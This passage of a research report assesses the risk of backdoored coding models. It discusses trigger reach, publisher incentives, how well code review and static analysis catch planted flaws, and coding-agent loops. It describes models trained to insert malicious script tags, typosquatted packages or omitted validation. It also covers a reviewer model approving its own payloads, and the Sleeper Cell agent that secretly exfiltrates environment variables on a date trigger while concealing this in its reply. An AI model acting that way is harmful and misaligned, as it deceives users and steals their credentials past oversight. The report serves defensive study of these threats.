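where *D* is the number of downloads, *u* the share that leads to regular use, *t* the share of those users who ever meet the trigger, and *s* the attack success rate. Take 3,700 downloads, and assume that one in ten leads to regular use and that one user in a hundred meets the trigger. With the 89% success rate from one of the experiments by Syros and colleagues, the backdoor reaches about three people. A more common trigger would reach more of them, but it would also give them more chances to notice. An attacker who wants to steal one valuable credential may be satisfied with three victims, provided that one of them has it.

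### What a publisher has, and what it could lose

The original publisher does not need to attract users to an altered copy. Under the same assumptions, a backdoor in a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, which has 3 million downloads a month, would produce about 2,700 victims from each month's downloads. The publisher can also test the backdoor alongside the rest of the model, and the publisher's valid signature would reassure users who check the files for tampering.

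A publisher could have a commercial motive too. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own confidential data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that whoever released the model can plant a backdoor that later lets them extract this data. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar imagines an intelligence agency secretly working with a large technology company, or infiltrating Hugging Face, to put a backdoor in a popular model. In this scenario, a foreign adversary adopts the model inside an isolated facility, where it sabotages uranium enrichment. The scenario is speculative, but for such an attacker one successful use might justify the whole operation.

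But a publisher has far more to lose than an anonymous uploader, who can abandon an account and open another. If a backdoor were found, customers could leave and governments could ban the publisher's products. Open release adds to the risk because the publisher can't take back the weights. Anyone who kept a copy can search it again years later with better tools, and others can repeat the test on identical weights.

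Deniability weakens this deterrent, but only in part. A publisher's expected loss is roughly

*p* × (*L*₁ + *a* × *L*₂)

where *p* is the chance that someone finds the harmful behaviour and *a* is the chance that people then believe it was deliberate. *L*₁ is the loss from having shipped a dangerous model at all, and *L*₂ is the further loss if the public blames the publisher for planting the danger. A plausible excuse, such as poisoned web data or an ordinary programming mistake, reduces *a*. It does little about *L*₁, because a bank that finds its coding model writing exploitable software has reason to drop the model whatever the cause.

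How plausibly a publisher can deny planting a backdoor also depends on what the backdoor does. A subtle flaw, such as a missing safety check in generated code, might pass for a mistake, but it is a less certain way to attack a particular target. A command that contacts an unfamiliar server only when a certain company's name appears would be much harder to explain, although the publisher could still blame a supplier or an employee.

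Concern for their reputation probably deters most established publishers from planting a backdoor for ordinary commercial gain. It is a weaker safeguard against a government that can compel a company to cooperate, since the government doesn't bear the company's losses. It also does little to stop a rogue employee. Zeng and colleagues warn about insiders who can change weights before release, and such a person could reach the publisher's users under its signature without its consent. Semgrep accepts that there is no public evidence of a deliberately poisoned popular model. Reputation may be one reason for this, but such models may also exist undetected.

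## Whether code review and static analysis catch the malicious code

Most software teams check code before it reaches customers, so malicious code from a backdoored model has to get past several checks. Typically a developer reads the model's suggestion, tries it out and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. Automated scanners search the changes for flaws, a language model may comment on them, and a colleague approves them before someone merges them into the program.

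How much code review and static analysis help depends on the payload. BadSeek's script tag, which loads a program from an unfamiliar domain, should be fairly easy to spot because nothing in the user's request explains it.

Shankar argues in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that reviewers might miss a backdoor, giving the example of a package name that is wrong by one letter. Programs borrow much of their code from shared packages, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one.

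A missing validation step is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. For example, if a web page puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, a visitor can type part of a query instead of a search word and read other people's records. A backdoored model could leave out the step that prevents this, and the page would still work normally for honest visitors.

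### Developers who accept a suggestion

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a backdoored coding model on real users. In its experiment, 30 professional developers from three companies worked on three short programming tasks. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had a tool that completed what they were typing, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen that the researchers had fine-tuned to suggest insecure code. The triggers were terms that a developer would naturally use for each task. The developers didn't know about the poisoning.

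The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's IP address by running a system command. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are for those who took the flaw from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
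| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the code-writing tool kept the planted flaw 70% to 90% of the time, and those who avoided it hadn't always detected it. In one task, three of the ten developers avoided the unsafe command, but one of them hadn't used the tool for that task and another had rejected the suggestion because he doubted it would work. Only one deliberately added a defence against malicious input.

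Nine out of ten developers without an AI tool wrote an unsafe database query, so a backdoor that produces such queries may add little to the existing danger. A backdoor did much more harm in the encryption task, where developers without the tool mostly copied a safe mode from documentation and web examples.

Twelve of the 30 participants worked in cybersecurity, and they did no better overall than the others. The study had only four of them in each group, so it could have missed a real difference. One of these experts said he was too rushed to check that his code was secure. Participants received $12 for tasks unrelated to their jobs, so they may also have taken less care than they would at work.

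*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with ChatGPT. The attacker uses a hijacked account or a malicious browser extension to make the assistant's code insecure, without altering any weights. Much as with a backdoored model, the developer gets working code with a flaw in it from a familiar assistant. The 21 participants were mostly graduate students with formal security training. They had unlimited time and usually spent about half an hour on two tasks, each with a planted flaw. Seven of the eight in the hijacked-account group missed both flaws, as did ten of the 13 in the browser-extension group.

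No participant recognised an attack, and only two reported anything odd. One noticed that the website's connection looked wrong but submitted insecure code anyway. The other submitted clean code but thought the strange text was left over from the previous participant's copying and pasting.

Participants who said they had considered that the assistant's output might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws (correlation −0.44, p = 0.04). But the researchers tested several such correlations and the others were not significant, so this one could easily be due to chance.

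Developers also miss flaws that nobody planted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw immediately that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant if there were other security concerns, and it pointed out one he hadn't thought of.

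These studies are small and all concern flaws that look like normal code. They suggest that most developers will accept an assistant's code when it lacks a validation step, but they don't show how many would accept a script tag from an unfamiliar domain. At least one person who tried BadSeek's demonstration noticed such a tag immediately.

### Harm before anyone reviews the code

Developers usually run code before they ask a colleague to review it. Shankar argues that a payload could therefore succeed on the developer's machine or in a test environment, even if a reviewer would have caught it later. On Hacker News, one reader added that some popular editor plugins run a project's tests automatically, so an attacker could take over the machine before the developer had looked at the code. Shankar, posting as sshh12, agreed and pointed to a mode of the coding tool Cursor that writes code and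 runs commands without asking. The danger is greater when the model acts as an agent in this way.

The objection is strongest for the misspelt package. Installing a package can run its publisher's code with the developer's access to files and passwords. The attacker may already have used that access by the time a reviewer notices the misspelling in the pull request.

The script tag does less harm before review. The attacker's program runs when the developer previews the page, but browsers normally prevent a web page from reading the rest of the computer, and anything the developer types into the page is probably made-up test data. The missing validation step does almost no harm at this stage, because an attacker can exploit it only once they can reach the running program.

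Isolation and dependency controls can limit the damage. A team can run new code in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains no real passwords or customer data and can connect only to approved addresses. A malicious package running there can steal little and has trouble sending it anywhere. The team can also restrict installation to a list of approved packages, so the misspelt name will normally produce an error instead of an attack.

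These measures answer much of Shankar's objection, but only where people use them. A company may isolate its official test servers while its developers try out suggestions on ordinary laptops that hold their passwords. The person who reviews additions to an approved list could also overlook the wrong letter. Neither measure stops malicious code from reaching the next stage. A script tag that did nothing in an isolated test will still run in customers' browsers if the team merges it.

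### How static analysis works

Static analysis automatically searches code for flaws without running it. The simplest method is pattern matching, in which a rule describes a piece of suspicious code and the scanner reports every match. A more thorough method, called data-flow tracking or taint analysis, follows a value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it.

In the student database from Oh's experiment, the flaw is that the program makes a query such as "find all students whose subject is history" by joining fixed text to whatever subject a visitor types. A pattern rule might report any database call in which the program joins pieces of text. This rule catches the flaw if the joining happens inside the call, but it may miss the flaw if the program builds the query several lines earlier. It also raises a false alarm when the programmer wrote both pieces of text and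 no visitor can change either of them.

Data-flow tracking gives each value a mark, T, which is 1 if a visitor might control the value and 0 otherwise. The scanner works out the marks with rules like these:

T(visitor's input) = 1

T(text fixed by the programmer) = 0

T(*a* joined to *b*) = max( T(*a*), T(*b*) )

T(*a* after a recognised cleaning step) = 0

The scanner raises an alarm if a value with T = 1 reaches the database as part of a query. Here the fixed text has T = 0 and the subject has T = 1, so the joined query has T = 1 and the scanner reports it, wherever in the program the joining happens. If the programmer first passes the subject through a recognised cleaning step, the query has T = 0 and the scanner raises no alarm. Joining two pieces of fixed text also gives T = 0, so the scanner avoids the pattern rule's false alarm.

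A scanner's result depends on its lists of inputs, dangerous uses and cleaning steps. If a team wrote its own cleaning function and that function isn't on the list, the scanner reports a flaw that isn't there. If the list includes a cleaning function that doesn't work, the scanner misses a real flaw. Ryu and colleagues describe a filter that should remove a certain punctuation mark but instead removes a different character that looks almost identical. A person reading the code would probably miss this too.

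Yan and colleagues examined the scanner rules for 247 kinds of vulnerability and sorted them into data-flow analysis, string matching and constant analysis. Constant analysis checks for values that should not be hard-coded or are hard-coded to an unsafe setting. It suits the two encryption flaws in Oh's study, which don't involve visitor input.

None of these methods identifies BadSeek's script tag as malicious in itself, because legitimate web pages also load scripts from other domains. A team could write a rule that reports every script from a domain outside an approved list. The rule would reliably catch the tag and would raise false alarms only for legitimate domains the team forgot to list.

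The misspelt package is similar, in that the line of code that loads it is valid and the program's data flow has no errors. A separate dependency checker can count how many letters must change to turn the package's name into that of a popular one. A difference of one letter is suspicious, although some legitimate packages also have similar names.

Whether a scanner catches a missing validation step depends on what is missing. The unprotected database query is a standard case for data-flow tracking. The profile update that took the user's identity from the request is much harder to catch, because it otherwise looks like normal profile-updating code. The code did not check whether the identity belonged to the person making the request. To report this flaw, a scanner would need a rule that users may change only their own profiles, and whether that rule applies depends on what the program is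 for.

### Detection and false alarms in AI-written code

*Broken by Default* (2026) measured how well CodeQL, a widely used scanner, finds flaws in code written by language models. An automated theorem prover had confirmed flaws in all 90 pieces of code tested, 68 in C and 22 in Python. CodeQL reported none of these flaws, even with its extended set of security rules.

A result of 0 out of 90 rules out a true detection rate much above 3% for code like this. CodeQL may still find flaws in other AI-written code, because this set contains only flaws that a theorem prover could confirm, and CodeQL's rules may not cover those. Ryu and colleagues used CodeQL and manual inspection to decide whether their participants' code was vulnerable, so they evidently expected it to find some common flaws.

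Every piece of code in the CodeQL test was vulnerable, so the test can't measure a false-positive rate. This is a serious gap, because a scanner that flagged every file would detect every flaw but be useless. Ryu and colleagues argue from experience that existing tools either miss flaws or produce many false positives. They add that developers need considerable skill to understand an alert and fix the problem, and can't safely ask a compromised assistant to do it for them.

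Correct alerts can also make a planted flaw hard to find. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of AI-written files on GitHub that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files. If a company had 10,000 such files and a backdoored model had planted a flaw in one of them, about 1,210 files would have alerts for ordinary reasons. Even if the scanner also caught the planted flaw, a reviewer would have to check roughly 1,200 files to be sure of finding it. Fixing every alert would remove the flaw, though the team wouldn't know that it was deliberate. If the team fixed only the most serious alerts, it might leave the flaw in place.

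A scanner probably catches a smaller share of malicious code than of ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can run the same scanner first and keep only the code that passes. Yan and colleagues report that CodeBreaker's disguised flaws got past five static analysers and several language models of the time, including GPT-4.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can in principle catch problems that no fixed rule describes, such as a script unrelated to the request. The evidence on how well models review code for security is mixed, partly because researchers have tested them in different ways.

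Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a commercial code review tool on vulnerable code from open-source projects. The tool often missed serious flaws, including unsafe database queries and web pages that would run a visitor's code. Most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and spelling. The tool was new at the time and the result is more than a year old, so it may be a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

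*Broken by Default* reports a more favourable result for code review. The researchers returned 89 of the proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked each model to review its own code for security vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%), whereas CodeQL had found none.

The explicit request probably helped, since a general request for review leaves open whether security matters more than style. The test also contained no sound code. A model asked to find a vulnerability may report one in any code, and this test would count that as a success. The 78.7% figure may therefore be much better than a team would get from a model that reviews a hundred harmless changes for each dangerous one.

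These were also accidental flaws. If the reviewer is the same backdoored model that wrote the code, its second look may be worthless. The chance that a flaw survives both a developer and a model reviewer is

P(survives) = P(developer misses it) × P(model misses it, given that the developer did)

If developers missed 80% of flaws of some kind and an unrelated model then missed 21% of those, about 17% would survive both reviews. If the reviewing model instead had a hidden rule to approve the flaw, it would miss nearly all of them, and about 80% would survive even though the team believed it had a working second check.

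BadSeek's planted prompt for code reviewers included a rule favouring work from Shankar's domain, but Shankar published no test of whether the model would approve its own script tag. A reviewer trained this way could still give sensible comments on other people's code, so a team that tested it on known bugs might be impressed.

Even a backdoor designed only for writing code could affect reviews. If the trigger is in one of the project's files, it may enter the model's input again when the model reviews the change. The effect would depend on the backdoor. For example, a model that learned to write a fixed command might produce that command in its review, where it would be useless to the attacker and fairly easy to notice.

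The obvious precaution is to review the code with a model from a different developer. If a third party altered and re-uploaded the suspect model, the clean original would also work, but if the publisher implanted the backdoor, there is no clean original to use. A fine-tuned or compressed version of the suspect model is a poor choice in either case, because it may have inherited the backdoor. Two unrelated models could also share a weakness if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages, but an attacker would find that much harder to arrange.

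### The colleague who approves the change

A reviewer who didn't request the code should be more likely to notice something odd than the developer who did, because the reviewer has less reason to want it finished. Several recent experiments have examined how people review code they believe an AI wrote, but the two largest found for this report did not measure how many flaws the reviewers caught.

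In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code each, three of which contained deliberate bugs. They varied whether a note said that the author had used AI, and whether it described the author as junior or senior. The AI note made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments, although some engineers may not have noticed it. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, so they may have seen nothing unusual in an author using it.

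Butler and colleagues at first made comments optional, but some participants left none even on code with deliberate bugs, so later participants had to write at least one. The researchers counted the comments but did not report how many identified a bug.

Researchers found that engineers rated the same code as less secure when it appeared to come from a junior author. The difference was small, but it suggests that reviewers judge security partly by who submitted the code. Malicious code submitted under a senior colleague's name would then be more likely to pass review.

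In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as written by a language model. Reviewers looked at the code with this label for up to 60% longer when it was complex. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the reviewers' eyes jumped between points, and this distance hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers told participants that the number they found would not be assessed.

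The extra time could still help, if reviewers have it. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

### When the number of changes doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers attribute only part of the rise to AI, and their main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

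The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

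The change looks larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, from 39 to 65. These figures are rough because the percentages and the volumes may not start from exactly the same months. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

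A person would thus have been less likely to comment on a payload in this company's code. This does not show that reviewers became careless, since someone can read a change closely and approve it without a comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The loss of scrutiny seems to come from the number of changes, not from a belief that AI-written code needs less attention.

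This evidence also comes from one company, with generous budgets for AI tools and an explicit target, and other projects vary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that another person had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

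*On Autopilot?* (2026), on the other hand, found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. The difference probably reflects which projects the researchers sampled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that AI-generated code, when reviewed, went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. These studies suggest that AI-written code often goes unreviewed, but gets at least normal attention when somebody does review it.

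The usual response to the backlog is more AI review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 39% to 46% used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, while 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. The survey found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of volume. At He's company, some changes eventually went through AI review and automatic approval, which makes it more important that the reviewing model is not the one suspected of having a backdoor.

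He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written pull requests. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they did not measure security flaws or other defects directly. The findings also offer little reassurance about backdoors, because developers reverse a change when it breaks something, and a page with a missing validation step keeps working until somebody exploits it.

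## Telling a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake

A single insecure answer is weak evidence that a coding model has a backdoor. Models that nobody has tampered with also leave out safety checks and recommend packages that don't exist.

### How often unmodified models make these mistakes

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks, 100 times each, without asking for secure code. They tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), with the five open-weight families in between.

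Every task in this set involves an operation that is easy to get wrong, so the rate in everyday programming is probably lower. *Broken by Default* used different prompts and judged the code differently, and found flaws in 48.4% to 62.4% of the output of seven mostly older models. There is no single normal rate to compare a suspect model with, so a tester has to run clean models on the same tasks.

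Invented package names are less common. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers included at least one of them. Small models that people run on their own machines can have much higher rates. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of the Python packages it mentioned, and one with 1.3 billion invented 35.6%.

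These results make Shankar's example, a package name that is wrong by one letter, a weaker sign of an attack. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 were a single edit away from a registered package. Some of these close matches are coincidences, since the two registries together hold about five million names.

### What would point to intent

An observation is evidence of planting only if it is more likely when the flaw was planted than when it was accidental. An unsafe database query is weak evidence, because clean models also write unsafe queries. The script tag that BadSeek inserts is much stronger evidence, because it points to Shankar's domain, which a clean model is unlikely to produce.

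The training data would be the most direct evidence, but investigators can rarely see it. BadSeek's 73 target prompts all favour Shankar's domain, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to train a coding model on them. Insecure examples alone would prove little, since they are common in public code. Even examples that were clearly planted might have come from an outsider's web pages.

Another clue is a payload that benefits an identifiable party, such as a command that sends data to a particular company's server. A dispute in October 2026 showed that this clue can be ambiguous. According to the Indian Express article *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, the Canadian developer Cohere found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing. The model's written reasoning had included a statement that it would not use external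 tools.

Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, so the model did the same elsewhere. Critics also objected that Cohere, a potential rival, had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete, and had not measured how often the model made such attempts unprompted. An address that belongs to the publisher fits an ordinary mistake at least as well as deliberate theft, since a publisher stealing data secretly would probably use a server that nobody could trace to it.

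Someone can also start to benefit from a mistake after the model has made it. Anyone can ask a model for code, note which packages it invents and register a malicious package under one of those names, a practice security researchers call slopsquatting. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. If a model recommends a malicious package, the package may therefore be the work of an opportunist who never tampered with the model.

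Recurrence across unrelated tasks is stronger evidence of a planted flaw for some payloads than for others. If the same unfamiliar domain appeared in web pages, installation scripts and email rules, it would probably not be a coincidence. But ordinary flaws also recur. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly every model wrote code that let an attacker forge log entries, in all five programming languages. When competing companies' models share a mistake, they probably learned it from similar training data.

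A flaw found in only one model is more suspicious than one that many models share, though clean models can have unique weaknesses too. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often ran a user's text as code, a mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped making. A careful attacker might confine the payload to one kind of task, so a model could be backdoored even if the flaw doesn't recur in other tasks.

A sharp change in behaviour under one condition comes closest to the definition of a backdoor, but the input itself may cause the change. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight models with insecure instructions in the surrounding code. The share of answers with a weakness of medium or higher severity rose from 2–5% to 77–92%. The models were following visible instructions, so this was prompt injection and needed no hidden rule. A tester can rule out prompt injection by using a condition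 unrelated to security, but irrelevant words can also change a clean model's behaviour.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such words in models trained on clean data. They call the resulting weaknesses natural backdoors, although nobody put them there. For each model, they chose a wrong output *y*, such as a verdict that a defective program is sound. They then searched for a variable name *t* that made this output as likely as possible when they inserted it into a program *x*:

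*t*\* = arg min over *t* of the average, across *x*, of −ln P( *y* | *x* with *t* inserted )

The search worked best on models that classify code. UniXcoder, an older model trained to detect defects, changed 62% of its verdicts in one direction and 74% in the other when given the best names. The effect was much weaker on models that generate text. When models summarised programs, the names changed a key word to its opposite, such as "open" to "close", in an average of 5.4% of cases for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. Backdoors that the researchers planted for comparison succeeded almost 100% of the time on defect detection.

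Chen and colleagues trace the weaknesses partly to unbalanced training data. For example, the word "filename" appears unusually often in code whose description mentions files, so a model can treat the word as a sign of file handling. In code searches that mentioned "file", programs with one trigger inserted ranked on average 31% of the way down the results, compared with 41% when the trigger lacked "filename". Changing the training settings had little effect on these weaknesses.

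The experiment is a limited guide to coding models because its versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder had only 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and no task asked a model to write insecure code. The name "natural" is also open to doubt. Chen and colleagues argue that their triggers differ from ordinary adversarial inputs because they exploit associations in the training data, but the most lopsided words did only slightly better than random words without an optimised search. Programmers may therefore seldom stumble on a combination that works.

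An investigator who searches a suspect model for triggers will probably find some even if nobody planted any. Finding one is little evidence of a planted flaw unless the same search on comparable clean models finds only much weaker triggers. At least in models that generate text, a trigger that works nearly every time is far harder to explain by skewed training data than one that works 5% of the time.

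### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, found a smaller effect in the widely used model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers gave the downloaded weights 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt, running each combination five times. One version said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the tasks. A language model scored the security of each answer, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also scored.

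R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers to prompts with no added words and in 27.2% of its answers to the Tibet version. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made its code significantly less secure.

CrowdStrike's researchers said they lacked enough information to determine the cause, but thought it "unlikely" that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and the researchers suggested that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. The association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

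The flaws also had no obvious beneficiary. Any attacker could exploit them, since they included passwords written into the code and websites that never checked who was logged in. Eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred would also be a poor way to attack a chosen target. Deliberate sabotage is still possible, since a small effect is easier to deny, but the innocent explanation accounts for the results without it.

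### How many prompts it takes

With a difference this small, chance matters. Suppose a tester suspects that a phrase raises a model's flaw rate from 20% to 27%. The tester writes many different tasks and runs each one once with the phrase and once without it. Only pairs with different results help to separate the two rates. If *c* is the share of pairs in which only the answer with the phrase is flawed, and *b* the share in which only the other answer is, the number of pairs needed is about

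*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c*) / (*c* − *b*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the two answers in a pair are unrelated, *c* = 0.27 × 0.80 = 0.216 and *b* = 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.146. Then

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.362 / 0.07² ≈ 580 pairs, or 1,160 answers.

In practice, a hard task tends to produce flaws both with and without the phrase, so fewer pairs are needed. If both answers were flawed in 15% of pairs, *b* would be 0.05, *c* would be 0.12, and about 270 pairs would be enough.

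Testing many phrases increases the number of pairs needed. With 120 harmless phrases and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about six would seem to matter. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the tester would need about 1,400 unrelated pairs per phrase instead of 580. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each version of the prompt, from only 50 different tasks, and doesn't mention adjusting for the number of versions in its account of the method. The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own, but the same effect across several related topics is more convincing.

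A dependable backdoor would take far less testing to detect. If a trigger raised the flaw rate from 20% to 89%, the same formula gives about a dozen pairs. The tester's problem would then be guessing the trigger, which may be a phrase nobody would think to try.

### The public record

As of November 2026, nobody has publicly shown that the original publisher of a coding model secretly planted a backdoor in it. Shankar released BadSeek with a backdoor, but he announced it and had altered another organisation's model. Anthropic's researchers built backdoored models for an experiment, which shows that it can be done. One reader cited this research in a comment under *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* and insisted that open models "definitely" contain backdoors, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to the public. According to The Indian Express, the US Department of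 Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products, but the order isn't evidence of a backdoor in the weights.

Attackers have put backdoors in the software around coding models. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of an editor extension for Anthropic's coding agent. It was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours on 29 October, and Cursor estimated that it affected at most 5,000 people. The extension added the attacker's login key to the user's machine and opened a connection to the attacker's server. There is no innocent reason for an editor extension to install a stranger's key. Researchers at the security firm Phorion could read these steps in the extension's code, but a model's weights contain no such readable steps.

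How much comfort the lack of a known case offers depends on how likely investigators were to find one. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a particular model has a publisher-implanted backdoor, and *d* the chance that somebody would have found and recognised it. If nobody has, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / ( *p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p* )

As an illustration, let's say *p* is 1%. If investigators would catch 90% of such backdoors, a clean record lowers the probability to 0.1%. If they would catch only 10%, it lowers the probability only to 0.9%.

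Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but it is probably low for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights, which don't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. Kirkwood complained to ITPro that Microsoft had recommended AI agents as auditors without giving their detection or false-positive rates.

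The value of *d* also varies with the payload. If a popular model had been adding the same strange address to thousands of people's web pages, somebody would probably have reported it by now, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence against crude backdoors with common triggers. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that makes the model skip one validation step when working for one particular company. A developer there might already have found the gap and fixed it as an ordinary bug.

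## What changes when the model runs commands itself

When a model only writes code, a person usually decides when to run it. A coding agent's harness can run a command as soon as the model writes it.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the "TODO" notes that programmers leave beside unfinished code. The harness sends the model this request with a system prompt and a list of tools. One tool might search files, and another might run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The list also specifies how the model should format a request for each tool.

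The model answers with a structured action that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a search for "TODO" in every file. If the format is right, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives. The model then either requests another action or writes its final answer. Syros and colleagues formalise step *k* of the loop roughly as follows:

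*a*ₖ = f(*c*ₖ; θ)

*o*ₖ = E(*a*ₖ)

*c*ₖ₊₁ = *c*ₖ ⊕ (*a*ₖ, *o*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the context, *a*ₖ is the action that a model with weights θ requests, and *o*ₖ is the result when the harness executes it. The symbol ⊕ means appending text.

A backdoored chat model that writes a command to delete files only displays text, but in this loop the harness runs the command, often with all the permissions of the user's account. Zeng and colleagues observe that the agent's permissions limit the damage, while the size of the change to the weights does not. An agent that can read access keys and use the network can send those keys to an attacker, even if the backdoor consists of only a few neurons.

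The trigger can also reach the model without the user typing it. In their tests, Syros and colleagues put it in a file's name or text, and it entered the context when the agent listed or read files for a harmless request, such as summarising a repository. Long tasks create more chances for this to happen. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If each result had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the trigger, the chance of it appearing at least once in 200 results would be about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

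Researchers had shown both effects by 2024. In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned agents to take malicious actions when a trigger appeared in the user's request or in a tool's result. Yang and colleagues also considered triggers in the agent's intermediate reasoning, and showed that a poisoned agent could misuse its tools and still give the expected final answer. Syros and colleagues point out that both studies used fairly short tasks and models that didn't write out long reasoning as newer ones do.

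### Sleeper Cell

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) backdoored Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small general-purpose reasoning model. When the system prompt contained a 2026 date, the model requested an extra command that sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker's online storage. The model also requested the command the user needed, and its reply described only that one.

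The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented conversations based on 1,000 routine programming requests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for producing the payload only on the trigger date and for not mentioning it. The finished model produced the payload in 99.6% of triggered responses and 0.7% of responses with earlier dates. They counted a response as successful if the model wrote the right command, whether or not the command would have worked.

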